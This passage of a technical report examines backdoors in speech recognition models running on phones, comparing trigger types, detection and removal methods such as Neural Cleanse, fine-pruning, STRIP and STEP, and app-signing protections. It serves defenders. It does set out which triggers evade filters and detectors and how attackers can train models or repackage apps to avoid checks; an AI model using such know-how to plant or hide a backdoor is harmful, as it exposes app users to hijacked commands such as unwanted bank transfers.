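Greater distance doesn't necessarily weaken this trigger, because a voice from across the room reaches the microphone with more echo. The attack worked at more than five metres. At 41 positions in one room, the success rate for commands ranged from 63.4% to 97.8%, and some closer positions gave lower rates. The success rate fell slightly when people walked around and sharply when the furniture was rearranged. In a different room of similar size and materials, the success rate for commands was only 36.7% to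 68.8%.

This makes the attack better suited to a smart speaker on a shelf than to a phone. The echo was so weak at 20 centimetres that the researchers used recordings from that distance as their clean examples in a preliminary test. Someone who holds a phone near their mouth would therefore probably not activate the backdoor, even in the right room. A phone lying on a table across the room would be more exposed. The researchers used three separate microphones and no phone.

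They also asked 30 volunteers to pick out poisoned clips. The volunteers identified 21.67% of the clips with room echo, compared with 76.66% of those with an audible tone and 49.54% of those with a 21 kHz tone. The last figure is surprisingly high for a sound that people can't hear. One possible reason is that the volunteers heard a faint click, like the one Koffas and colleagues noticed at the start of their tone when they played it too loudly.

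### Triggers recorded by phones

The *STEP* study provides the best recent evidence on phone microphones. Wang and colleagues played clips through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them with an Honor Magic4 Pro, an iPhone 12 and an LG Wing. Each clip contained a sine tone, an everyday sound or a room's echo as the trigger. On speaker recognition, all three triggers activated the backdoor every time on all three phones.

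The test used only ten clips for each trigger, and a trigger that worked on 80% of clips would still succeed on all ten about 11% of the time. The trigger was also already in each clip before playback, so the test didn't show whether a trigger played separately would work while someone was speaking close to the phone. The speech models ran on a computer rather than on the phone.

The table compares the playback tests by what recorded the sound and where the model ran.

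| Test | Trigger | Recorded by | Model ran on | Distance and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | 21 kHz tone | Huawei P9 Lite | The same phone, in a test app | Over 80% up to 1 m with the better speakers, but only in silence |
| Lan and colleagues | Computed noise | Laptops | Computer | Over 80% at 1 m in a lab, over 60% in a restaurant |
| Chen and colleagues, *Devil in the Room* | Room echo | Three separate microphones | Computer | Worked beyond 5 m, but failed more often after furniture moved |
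| Wang and colleagues, *STEP* | Tone, everyday sound or room echo | Three phones | Computer | 100% for speaker recognition in one meeting room |
| Yun and colleagues | Siren | MacBook | Computer | Word error rate above 80% at 1 m |

Only Koffas and colleagues' model ran on a phone, and their trigger is the one that an ordinary 16 kHz app would filter out. The other triggers may still work on phones, because a model performs nearly the same calculation on a phone as on a computer, and the *STEP* recordings show that phone microphones can capture some triggers well enough. The effect of the app's own processing is less certain. Averaging scores over several clips might protect a keyword spotter from a short trigger, but it wouldn't help a transcription app that processes a whole sentence at once.

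## Can a backdoor be found or removed before the app ships?

A developer can find or remove some backdoors before release, but no available test can show that a speech model has none. How much an examiner can find or remove depends mainly on what they have access to.

| What the examiner holds | Checks that are possible | What these checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and the model trained on it | Looking for false labels, odd sounds and clips that affect the model unusually | A backdoor inherited from a checkpoint |
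| A trainable checkpoint | Reconstructing triggers, pruning, fine-tuning | A backdoor that appears only after conversion |
| Only the converted file | Running test clips, comparing the file with a trusted original | Any trigger that nobody thinks to play |

Researchers developed most of these methods for images. In 2023, Lan and colleagues counted only four defences that had proved effective on audio. Two of them, fine-tuning and fine-pruning, change the model, and the other two look for suspicious inputs.

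### Checks on the training data

Listening to clips and comparing their labels with a trusted recogniser's output can expose false labels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes activation clustering, a way to find poisoned clips from the trained model's internal responses. The examiner records how strongly each unit in one of the model's last layers responds to every clip labelled "off", then sorts the clips into two groups by the similarity of those responses. Poisoned clips tend to form a small group of their own because the model recognises them by the trigger and clean clips by the word.

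Sorting clips by label also makes the poisoned ones a larger share of their group. In the ten-word recogniser by Koffas and colleagues, 80 poisoned clips were 0.59% of the training data but would be about 6% of the clips labelled "off" if the words were equally common. The method is likely to work less well against FlowMur, whose poisoned clips contain both the trigger and the correct word.

*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that screens the recordings themselves. The trigger it was tested on raised the pitch of a voice and added a short, high-pitched signal. The program measured each clip's pitch, its energy above 4 kHz and its energy at the signal's expected frequencies. On recordings from LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb, the attack success rate fell from 95% to between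 5% and 15%. Of 3,206 accounts, the program wrongly flagged 58 and set aside 171 for manual review.

The researchers knew which attack to look for and tuned the program to catch it. It doesn't check for rain, a room's echo or a particular person's voice used as a trigger. It also leaves the model unchanged, so it can't repair a backdoored checkpoint.

### Comparing a model with a trusted original

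A developer who has a trusted original of the model can check the packaged copy against it instead of searching for triggers. The quickest way is to compare hashes. If the model in the finished app package has the same hash as the file the developer tested, nobody has replaced it since the test.

The developer can check a converted model by converting the trusted checkpoint again, with the same tool version and settings, and comparing the hashes of the two converted files. The hashes should match if the tool always produces identical output. The converted file's hash can't be checked against the original checkpoint's, because conversion rewrites the file.

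A developer who has the original model can compare its graph with the graph of the model being checked. A graph lists a model's operations and the connections between them. DeepPayload's trigger detector and selector would appear as operations that the original doesn't have. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor added by retraining the existing weights, because retraining them doesn't change the graph.

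Comparing the weights will show that the model was retrained, but legitimate retraining changes them too. The pattern of changes is sometimes informative. If a supplier claims to have retrained only the last layer but the first ten layers also differ, the developer should ask for an explanation.

### Why a converted file is hard to test

Many backdoor tests need gradients, but TensorFlow Lite lacks automatic differentiation, the feature that computes them, according to *ModelObfuscator* (2023). Quantisation also makes the gradient zero, because rounding cancels most small changes to a weight. An examiner therefore can't fine-tune the model file or run the usual search for triggers.

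A tester can estimate gradients by changing one input at a time, but this is slow. The ten-word recogniser has 98 × 40 = 3,920 inputs. If each run took five milliseconds, one search step would take about 20 seconds per clip, and a search needs many steps and clips.

A better approach is to turn the file back into a trainable model. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes converting a TensorFlow Lite file to ONNX, adjusting the operations that cause problems, and converting the result to PyTorch. This worked for most of the models tested, with only small differences in the results. The paper uses the rebuilt models for adversarial attacks, but a defender could use them to search for triggers.

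This would also help with backdoors that quantisation activates, because the rebuilt model should keep the rounded weights and so the backdoor should be active in it. But the rebuilt model may not reproduce the phone's arithmetic exactly, so the examiner should also test any suspicious sound on the converted file.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An examiner with a trainable model can try to work out the trigger without ever having heard it. The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. Forcing a clean model to give a certain answer for every input takes a large change, but in a backdoored model a change the size of the trigger is enough. The examiner needs the model, some correctly labelled clean examples and a graphics processor, and then follows three steps:

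1. Pick one label and find the smallest change that makes the model give that label for nearly all the clean examples.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the changes and flag any label that needed a much smaller change than the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested this on image models, where the change replaces some of the pixels. The closest equivalent for speech adds the same sound δ to every clip and minimises

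average of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), t) + μ · size of δ

where t is the label under test and μ controls how strongly the search favours quiet sounds. The program starts with faint noise and uses gradients to adjust it step by step. If the real trigger can occur anywhere in a clip, the program should also shift δ around during the search.

Suppose the search gives these sizes for a ten-word recogniser:

| yes | no | up | down | left | right | on | off | stop | go |
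|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 47 | 55 | 49 | 61 | 50 | 58 | 12 | 53 | 46 |

The word "off" stands out, and an anomaly index shows by how much:

anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × median of all such distances)

The median size is 51, and the median distance from it is 4. The index for "off" is therefore 39 / (1.4826 × 4) = 6.6, while "left", the next furthest from the median, has an index of 1.7. The usual threshold is 2, as in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

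That threshold will produce false alarms. If the sizes for a clean model follow a bell curve, about one clean ten-word model in five will have at least one word that looks suspiciously easy to force. The examiner can check a flagged word by playing the reconstructed sound to an unrelated model that recognises the same words. If only the suspect model outputs that word, a backdoor is much more likely.

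The index is useless for a wake-word detector with only two outputs, "wake word" and "anything else". Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so both get an index of 0.67, however different they are. The examiner would instead have to compare the size for the wake word with results from other detectors known to be clean.

### Triggers and models that defeat the search

The search works best for a trigger that is one fixed, fairly quiet sound, such as a tone or a short burst of noise, because a single added sound δ can represent it. A siren as loud as the speech violates the assumption that the trigger is small. A single δ can't represent a room's echo, a higher pitch or a different voice, because the change each one makes to the audio depends on the recording.

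*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for dealing with the same problem in images, where a trigger can be a change of style. The method trains a small network to find image transformations that push the tested model's internal features into the same narrow pattern, whatever the image shows. It needs only about ten clean examples per label, and it correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored, on average, across four image datasets and seven attacks. A similar network could perhaps learn to shift pitch or change a voice, but the researchers did not test speech.

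Transcription is harder because there is no short list of labels to try. A recogniser that chooses from 50,000 pieces of text at each step has about 3 × 10²³ possible outputs of just five pieces. An examiner can test a few dangerous phrases, such as a request for a bank transfer, but not every possible output. Some backdoors have no fixed output to search for, such as one that adds a "not", or the siren backdoor by Yun and colleagues, which makes the encoder's output useless. Yun and colleagues rejected several defences designed for image and text models because those defences assume that the attacker has chosen a particular label.

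The search can also fail on models that do have a list of labels. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports this failure for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Neural Cleanse found changes that worked more than 99% of the time on both clean and backdoored versions, so it couldn't tell them apart.

### Removing a backdoor by pruning

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Pruning switches off the units that respond least to clean speech, on the assumption that the backdoor uses those units. Fine-pruning then retrains the remaining units on clean examples to recover the accuracy lost in pruning.

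*Towards Robust Speech Models* (2025) reports the most optimistic recent result for speech, with a clean accuracy of 99.4% and an attack success rate below 1.5% "in most scenarios". The defence passes the defender's recordings through a network that separates speech from noise, then uses the cleaned recordings for fine-pruning. The researchers used 4,000 three-second clips from AISHELL, a collection of Mandarin speech, and kept 18% of them (720 clips, or 36 minutes of audio) for the defence. They call the task speech recognition, but the ten labels stand for speakers, not words.

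The low attack success rate holds for added noise but not for changes to the voice. These are the results with 1% of the training data poisoned:

| Trigger | Attack success rate after the defence |
|---|---|
| Aeroplane noise | 1.43% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden high tone | 22.57% |
| Conversion to another voice | 26.86% |

In another test, which used aeroplane, bird, train and buzzer sounds as triggers, the attack success rate was below 3% for all four. The defence should handle these triggers best, because its first step removes background noise. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the data instead of 1%, the voice-conversion attack succeeded substantially more often.

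The defence is also hard to use in practice, because it stops pruning once the attack success rate falls below a chosen level, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. They would have to stop when clean accuracy begins to fall, which may be too early or too late. The speech model tested was also very simple, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work on Whisper or other large recognisers.

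Other studies also found that backdoors triggered by changes to the voice are hard to remove. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), the source of the pitch and voice-conversion triggers, found that both largely survived fine-tuning and pruning. It says they resist pruning because they affect the whole clip. Mohammadi and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduces the pitch trigger's success rate only to 65%. Lan and colleagues found that fine-pruning also failed against FlowMur, although it worked on two simpler attacks.

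Yun and colleagues tried to remove their siren backdoor from HuBERT, a speech encoder with 95 million weights, by fine-pruning. The table gives the word error rate after they removed different shares of the model.

| Share removed | Clean speech | Speech with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Removing 60% weakened the backdoor considerably but doubled the error rate on ordinary speech to almost one word in four, which few developers would accept in an app they ship.

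### Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning did better in the same study, but only with much more training than usual. The backdoor survived the standard procedure, which used 10 hours of transcribed speech and 25,000 updates to the weights. With at least 80 hours and 80,000 updates, the word error rate on speech with the siren fell below 20%, compared with 14.4% for a clean model, so most of the damage had gone. This training took about 12.8 times as long as the standard procedure.

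An attacker can make fine-tuning less effective by using more data to install the backdoor. When Yun and colleagues increased the attacker's data from about 100 to 200 hours, the backdoor became somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning on up to 60 hours of speech. Fine-tuning on more than 60 hours weakened it again.

Yun and colleagues used 80 hours of transcribed speech from the public LibriSpeech collection, which a team working in English can also get for free. For many other languages, and for tasks such as emotion recognition, that much labelled speech may not exist. Some backdoors take far less effort to remove. Krčo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated the voice-activated backdoor in Whisper-medium, but did not do so reliably in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

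If the examiner has reconstructed the trigger, fine-tuning can be much more precise. Wang and colleagues' *Neural Cleanse* includes a method that retrains the model on examples with the reconstructed trigger and the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. For a command recogniser, the developer would add the reconstructed sound to clips of all ten words and keep their true labels.

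### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests will catch more backdoors, but in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are some backdoors no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

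Their first construction works on any classifier and relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature check that makes the model give the attacker's output whenever the input contains a valid signature. Someone without the key can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if they have the model's weights. The backdoor can also survive fine-tuning. But the researchers didn't try to hide the signature check, so an examiner with the original model could notice the extra operations in the graph.

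The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally on the correct data but hides a secret pattern in the initial random weights. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from truly random ones. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the pattern to an input.

This stronger proof covers only two types of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random while training sets the output layer. A modern keyword spotter or transcription model has many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. Whether someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in Whisper is therefore unproven either way.

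The triggers would also be hard to use through a microphone. Both constructions require small, precise changes to the numbers the model receives, which a loudspeaker and a room's echoes would distort. The researchers say that error-correcting codes could make the signature version less fragile, but they did not test this on audio. An app that transcribes uploaded audio files would be an easier target, because the attacker controls every sample in the file.

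The theory is more encouraging for ordinary data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through false labels can't get this kind of protection. The model had to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. An app developer would struggle to get those examples, because they would need recordings they already knew contained the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

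A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can be done without even looking at the weights, provided that the true rule linking inputs to labels has a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody has a formula for which sounds count as the word "stop", so it is hard to see how a developer could show that speech meets this condition.

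### A test sequence for a small team

A small team can't rule out every backdoor, but it can catch careless attacks and most accidental mix-ups with a few days' work. The order of the steps matters because a fault that appears between two of them is much easier to trace.

1. **Check the source.** Download the checkpoint from its original publisher, not from a copy on someone else's account, and record its version and hash. If a contractor trained the model, ask for the training data and the settings as well, and check the labels with a trusted recogniser.

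2. **Test the checkpoint.** Assemble a fixed set of perhaps 2,000 clips, including recordings made on real phones by people of different ages and accents. Use some speech that the publisher is unlikely to have trained on. Add versions with sirens, rain, beeps, tones, room echo and changes of pitch, and look for outputs that recur without good reason. For a model with a short list of commands, reconstruct a trigger for each one. If the team has enough clean speech, fine-tune the model and run all the tests again.

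3. **Convert the model.** Use an official copy of the conversion tool on a machine that few people can access. Record the tool's version, the settings and the hash of the result. Convert the model a second time and check whether the hashes match.

4. **Test the converted file on the same clips.** Compare the outputs clip by clip, because an average can hide a pattern. Suppose the checkpoint and the converted file disagree on 12 of the 2,000 clips. If the 12 errors are scattered across different words, rounding is the likely cause. If 11 of them have changed to "off", the team should find out what those clips have in common before releasing anything. Repeat the test on several phones with different processors.

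Before release, the team should extract the model from the finished app package and check that its hash matches that of the file from step 4. If anyone has converted the model again since, even with the same settings, the new file needs the same test.

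## Can the phone detect triggers while the app is running?

If pre-release tests miss a backdoor, the app can still try to stop it when the trigger reaches the microphone. Simple filters remove some triggers with little downside, and researchers have built detectors that catch many others. But none of the studies below measured a detector on a phone, and at the published error rates almost every alarm would be false.

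### Filtering the sound

A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a chosen limit. According to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), most voice-controlled systems already remove frequencies above 20 kHz, which is enough to stop the 21 kHz tone that Koffas and colleagues used.

A strong ultrasonic signal can make a microphone produce new frequencies in the audible range, which then pass through the filter as ordinary sound. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes an earlier backdoor with triggers that imitate these frequencies, so an attacker can activate it with a sound nobody hears. The attacker would need a special ultrasonic loudspeaker, and a large, powerful one to reach a phone from outside a home.

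A lower limit removes more triggers but also more speech. *GDBack* reports how lowering the limit affected three speaker identification models and its own trigger, which delays frequencies around 4 kHz. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Model | No filter | Resampled to 8 kHz | Low-pass at 3.4 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% / 99.70% | 10.32% / 91.81% | 13.59% / 98.92% |
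| x-vector | 99.56% / 98.71% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 13.39% / 96.82% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33% / 94.89% | 55.60% / 96.72% | 94.13% / 98.21% |

Filtering made the first two models almost useless. Their high attack success rates are hard to interpret, because a model that misidentifies most filtered voices might output the attacker's target even without a trigger. RawNet3's result is clearer because it still recognised 94% of speakers after low-pass filtering, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger's formula gives a delay of about 12 milliseconds at 4 kHz and about 2 milliseconds at 3.4 kHz, so the filter leaves part of the trigger in place. The trigger also worked when a phone's loudspeaker played it to a computer one metre away, with success rates of 78% to 99%.

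The backdoor by Krčo and colleagues is triggered by a voice, so there is no added sound for the phone to remove. Limiting speech to the telephone band nearly halved the backdoor's average success rate on Whisper-medium, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 49 percentage points. A spread that large across three runs means the filter almost eliminated the backdoor in one run and barely affected it in another. Voice anonymisation works better, but it loses that advantage if the attacker trains the backdoor to withstand it.

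### Removing everything except speech

A voice activity detector is a small model that estimates whether each short piece of audio contains speech, so the app can discard the rest. Bartolini and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model and a plausible choice for a phone, on poisoned recordings. Sounds such as a finger snap or a car horn then added a command like "reboot" or "turn left" to the transcript. To protect the model, they used a detector called Silero VAD to score pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds and deleted those with low scores.

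This defence almost eliminated the attack for finger snaps and the noise of a hydraulic lift, but when a car horn followed speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. Silero VAD's score for each piece of audio also depends on earlier pieces, and the researchers suspect that the speech before the horn raised the horn's score. Their recommended settings increased the word error rate from 1% to 4%, and the harshest increased it to as much as 9.5%. The experiments used digital files. The recogniser still ran faster than real time with the extra processing, but the researchers give no timings for a phone.

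A voice activity detector can delete a horn that sounds between sentences, but deleting one that sounds during a word would delete the word too. It also leaves in place a raised pitch, a room's echo or a particular person's voice, because these are part of the speech. *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (2023) used a short stretch of added silence as its trigger and reports that Silero VAD and another detector missed it. Bartolini and colleagues think different settings might have helped.

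### Mixing a clip with other speech

More general detectors change a clip and check how the model's output changes. Suppose someone says "left" and a ten-word recogniser labels it correctly. If the app mixes in another person saying "stop", the model's confidence will probably drop. But if the clip contains a strong trigger for "off", the model may keep outputting "off" with high confidence, whatever the app mixes in.

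*STRIP* (2019) introduced this test for images, and Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to speech. They mixed each clip with 100 others and measured the model's uncertainty about each mixture by its entropy:

entropy = −(y₁ · log₂ y₁ + y₂ · log₂ y₂ + …)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives to each word. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 3.32 when it considers ten words equally likely. The detector raises an alarm if the average over the 100 mixtures is unusually low.

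Gao and colleagues tested the detector on spoken digits with a noise trigger. With the threshold set to flag 3% of clean clips, it missed 3.55% of working triggers on one network and 5.45% on another. At 0.5%, it missed 8.05% and 9.25%.

In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2026) present a refinement they first published at a conference in 2024. Because recordings differ in loudness, they adjust each added clip to a tenth of the power of the clip under test. While flagging 2% of clean clips, their detector missed at most 1.1% of triggers on a simple convolutional network. On a recurrent network, which they describe as light enough for mobile devices, it missed between 2.75% and 11.15%. One of their three triggers is a 6 kHz pulse, well within the range of human hearing, although they call it ultrasonic and inaudible.

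SpeechGuard also tries to repair flagged clips so that the user doesn't have to repeat a command. A second network estimates which parts of the spectrogram belong to the trigger and mutes them. This reduced the attack success rate from at least 97% to below 10%, and the recogniser then correctly recognised between 61% and 95% of the repaired commands. The repair sometimes damages speech that never had a trigger. In the worst case, it reduced accuracy on clean clips from 96.90% to 60.44%.

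### How STEP works

Mixing is a poor test for fragile triggers. A room's echo may stop working once other speech covers it, so the clip behaves much like a clean one. Wang and colleagues designed STEP, their 2026 detector, to use this fragility as a second warning sign. It changes each clip in two ways:

1. It mixes the clip with other people's speech at three strengths, using five random clips each time. For each strength, it records how often the model's answer changes.
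2. It applies 11 milder distortions, such as noise, extra echo, low-pass filtering and a change of speed. These shouldn't alter what a listener understands. It records whether each one changes the answer.

The table shows the pattern STEP looks for.

| Clip | Answer after mixing | Answer after mild distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | Changes often | Rarely changes |
| Speech with a strong added sound | Rarely changes | May or may not change |
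| Speech with a fragile trigger, such as room echo | Changes often | Changes often |

STEP needs only the model's final answer, known as a hard label, not its probabilities. It also doesn't depend on what the label means, so the same method works for commands and speaker identities.

Since nobody knows in advance what a trigger will sound like, STEP learns from clean clips alone. This is one-class scoring. A small program learns the usual pattern of changed answers for clean clips and gives a new clip a higher score the more it departs from that pattern. STEP does this separately for mixing and distortion, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, and combines them:

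combined score = (1 − β) · distortion score + β · mixing score

STEP gives more weight to whichever score varies less among clean clips. If the variance is 0.03 for distortion and 0.01 for mixing, the weight on the mixing score, β, is (1/0.01) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.03) = 0.75. A clip with a distortion score of 0.2 and a mixing score of 0.9 then gets a combined score of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.725. STEP raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold set with clean clips.

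### How well STEP works

Wang and colleagues tested STEP and STRIP on the same seven attacks against a speaker identification model. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector flags clean clips at the same rate as it misses triggered ones.

| Trigger | STEP, equal error rate | STRIP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 0.51% | 0.77% |
| Everyday sound | 0.31% | 0.12% |
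| "Ultrasonic" tone | 0.06% | 0.52% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | 8.47% | 14.51% |
| Change of emotion | 6.78% | 29.67% |
| Musical style | 8.13% | 18.97% |
| Room echo | 7.53% | 30.19% |
| Mean | 4.54% | 13.54% |

STEP's mean AUROC, the chance that a random triggered clip scores higher than a random clean one, was 97.92%, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. The comparison may slightly understate STRIP's performance, because Wang and colleagues used 10 mixtures per clip, while Gao and colleagues used 100. The supposedly ultrasonic tone also inflates STEP's mean, since a recording sampled at 16 kHz can't contain ultrasound. Without that trigger, STEP's mean equal error rate is 5.3%.

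Using both mixing and distortion helps STEP because each detects some triggers better than the other. For room echo, STEP's AUROC was 58.13% with mixing alone, little better than guessing, and 94.04% with distortion alone. For the sine tone, it was 99.84% with mixing alone and 89.52% with distortion alone.

Three detectors designed for images failed on the same speech model. One of them, SCALE-UP, amplifies the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. Speech models often adjust every clip to the same loudness first, so the amplification has no effect.

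STEP did worse on networks more like a phone's keyword spotter. On spoken commands, its equal error rate was 10.6% for a convolutional network and 11.7% for a recurrent one. It did best on speaker verification, at 1.2%, but that test used only one attack, with a trigger equivalent to a fixed tone.

Wang and colleagues also ran STEP on the triggered clips from their over-the-air test with three phones. About 175 of the 180 clips activated the backdoor, and STEP detected all of those. The researchers don't report how many clean clips STEP flagged after the same playback, which matters because a loudspeaker and a room also distort clean speech.

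### Why most alarms would be false

An error rate of 4.54% is high when triggers are rare. If someone gives an app 200 clean commands a day, STEP would raise about 9 false alarms (200 × 0.0454).

Suppose also that one clip in 100,000 contains a trigger. The share of alarms that are real is

p · (1 − e) / (p · (1 − e) + (1 − p) · e)

where p is the share of clips with a trigger and e the equal error rate. In 100,000 clips, STEP would raise about 4,540 false alarms and have a 95% chance of catching the one trigger. Only about one alarm in 4,800 would be real, and the user would see nine alarms a day for about a year and a half before a real one. Both usage figures are assumptions, and the second is probably generous, since most apps presumably have no backdoor and all of their alarms would be false.

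On the same assumptions, a single phone would take 137 years to encounter 100 triggered clips, the number Xin and Lv used to train SpeechGuard's repair network. So a developer would have to guess the trigger and make the training clips artificially.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more triggers. At the strictest setting that Gao and colleagues tested, someone who gives 200 commands a day would get one false alarm a day, and about one alarm in 540 would be real. A better approach is to check fewer clips. If an app runs STEP only on spoken payments, someone who makes two a week would get a false alarm about once every 11 weeks.

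The calculation also changes when an attacker tries repeatedly. If one in 1,000 attempts to pass a bank's voice check contained a trigger, about one alarm in 49 would be real, which might justify asking for a PIN.

### The cost of checking every clip

STEP runs the model 26 extra times per clip, 15 for mixing and 11 for distortion. The detectors by Gao and by Xin and Lv need 100 extra runs. This table estimates the total time, assuming that the phone does the runs one after another. The single-run times are assumed, not measured.

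| Task | One run | With STEP | With 100 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 5 milliseconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Speaker verification | 50 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Transcription | 1 second | 27 seconds | 101 seconds |

The estimates don't include the time needed to create the altered clips. Wang and colleagues point out that a processor can handle the copies as a batch. That helps on the powerful graphics cards they used, but a phone has less spare capacity, and batching doesn't reduce the total computation. Checking a keyword spotter's occasional commands looks practical, but checking every second of audio for hours would multiply the work by 27 and drain the battery.

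The transcription row is hypothetical because STEP doesn't yet work on transcripts. A small change in wording after a distortion is normal, so the detector would have to measure how much two transcripts differ instead of checking whether they match.

Wang and colleagues ran STEP on two Nvidia L40 cards, and Gao and colleagues used a Tesla K80 through Google's Colab service. Xin and Lv give no phone measurements, even for the network they consider suitable for phones. Speed, memory use and battery drain on a phone are therefore unknown.

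### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who controls the training can train the model to evade a known detector. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) did this against STRIP, using images of handwritten digits. The training penalised any shift in entropy, so images with the trigger produced about the same range of entropy values as clean ones, and no threshold could separate them.

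Wang and colleagues leave such attacks on STEP as an open problem. They expect them to be difficult because a trigger that survives distortion will tend to dominate when mixed with other speech, which makes it detectable. A person's voice may be an exception. The backdoor by Krčo and colleagues remained largely effective with added noise or moderate echo, much as ordinary recognition does. Mixing in other voices might well stop it, as it does ordinary recognition. If so, the victim's speech would appear clean in both of STEP's tests, but nobody has tried this.

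### Asking the user to confirm

An app can also limit the harm without detecting the trigger. In the bank-transfer experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the victim could have refused the transfer if an app had shown the amount and recipient and waited for a tap. This confirmation step would work for any trigger, including the victim's own voice, and would need no extra model runs.

The confirmation must not go through the same speech model, because a backdoor could turn a spoken "no" into "yes". It also needs to show the exact action, because the victim could not spot an added transfer from a prompt like "Continue with your request?"

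People stop reading confirmation prompts that appear too often, so an app should reserve them for actions such as paying, unlocking a door or switching off a burglar alarm. The app can confirm these actions every time without needing a detector. A detector would be more useful for actions that matter but are too frequent to confirm, such as sending messages. If it flagged a possible trigger, the app could display the message's text and wait a few seconds before sending it, so a false positive would only cause a short delay.

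## How can an app protect its model from being copied or replaced?

Integrity means that the phone runs the model the developer tested and not a replacement. Developers may also want secrecy, which means that outsiders can't read the model. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, anyone can read a public checkpoint even if it has a valid signature, and an encrypted model can still be replaced if another app can overwrite it.

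| Threat | Integrity protection | Secrecy protection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file on a user's phone or during a download | Stops it, if the app checks the file | Doesn't stop it |
| Someone distributes a repackaged app with a backdoored model | Lets a server recognise the copy, but people can still install it | Makes a matching replacement harder to build |
| Someone copies the model to sell it or to prepare adversarial examples | No effect | Makes it harder |
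| The released model already has a backdoor | No effect | Makes the backdoor harder to find |

A backdoored checkpoint passes every integrity check, because the phone is running exactly what the developer released.

Most published defences for phone models aim to keep the model secret. Huang and colleagues' *SoK* survey lists the attacks that each defence counters, and only one tool, MMGuard, is listed as a defence against backdoors. The obfuscation tools, enclaves and watermarks on the list address copying and, in some cases, adversarial examples.

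### What an app's signature covers

Every Android app needs a digital signature. According to the Android Open Source Project, the signing method introduced with Android 7 hashes the whole app package, and the developer signs the result with a private key. The phone checks the signature when someone installs the app. If an attacker changes a single weight in the ten-word recogniser's .tflite file, the hash no longer matches and the phone rejects the package.

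Repackaging gets around Android's signature check because the attacker signs the altered package with their own key. Android accepts self-signed certificates without checking them with a central authority, so the new signature is valid. But it only proves that nobody has changed the package since the attacker signed it.

The rules for iPhones are stricter. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all executable code needs a certificate from Apple, which first verifies the developer's real-world identity. Outside the EU, the App Store is the normal source of apps, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. To distribute a repackaged app through the App Store, an attacker would need a developer account and would have to pass Apple's review, in which Apple looks for apps that don't work as described or have obvious bugs.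 The review might catch a clumsy copy of a well-known app, but a recogniser that fails only when the audio contains a trigger would probably pass.

The hashes in an Apple signature cover an app's resources as well as its code, according to Apple's *A Peek Behind the Code Signing Curtain*, so they should cover a bundled model. Neither an Apple nor an Android signature can cover a model that the app downloads later, because a signature covers only what is in the package. Apple also runs checks while an app is running, but these concern executable code, and a model file is data. A developer who delivers a transcription model by download therefore has to add a separate check.

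### Checks inside the app

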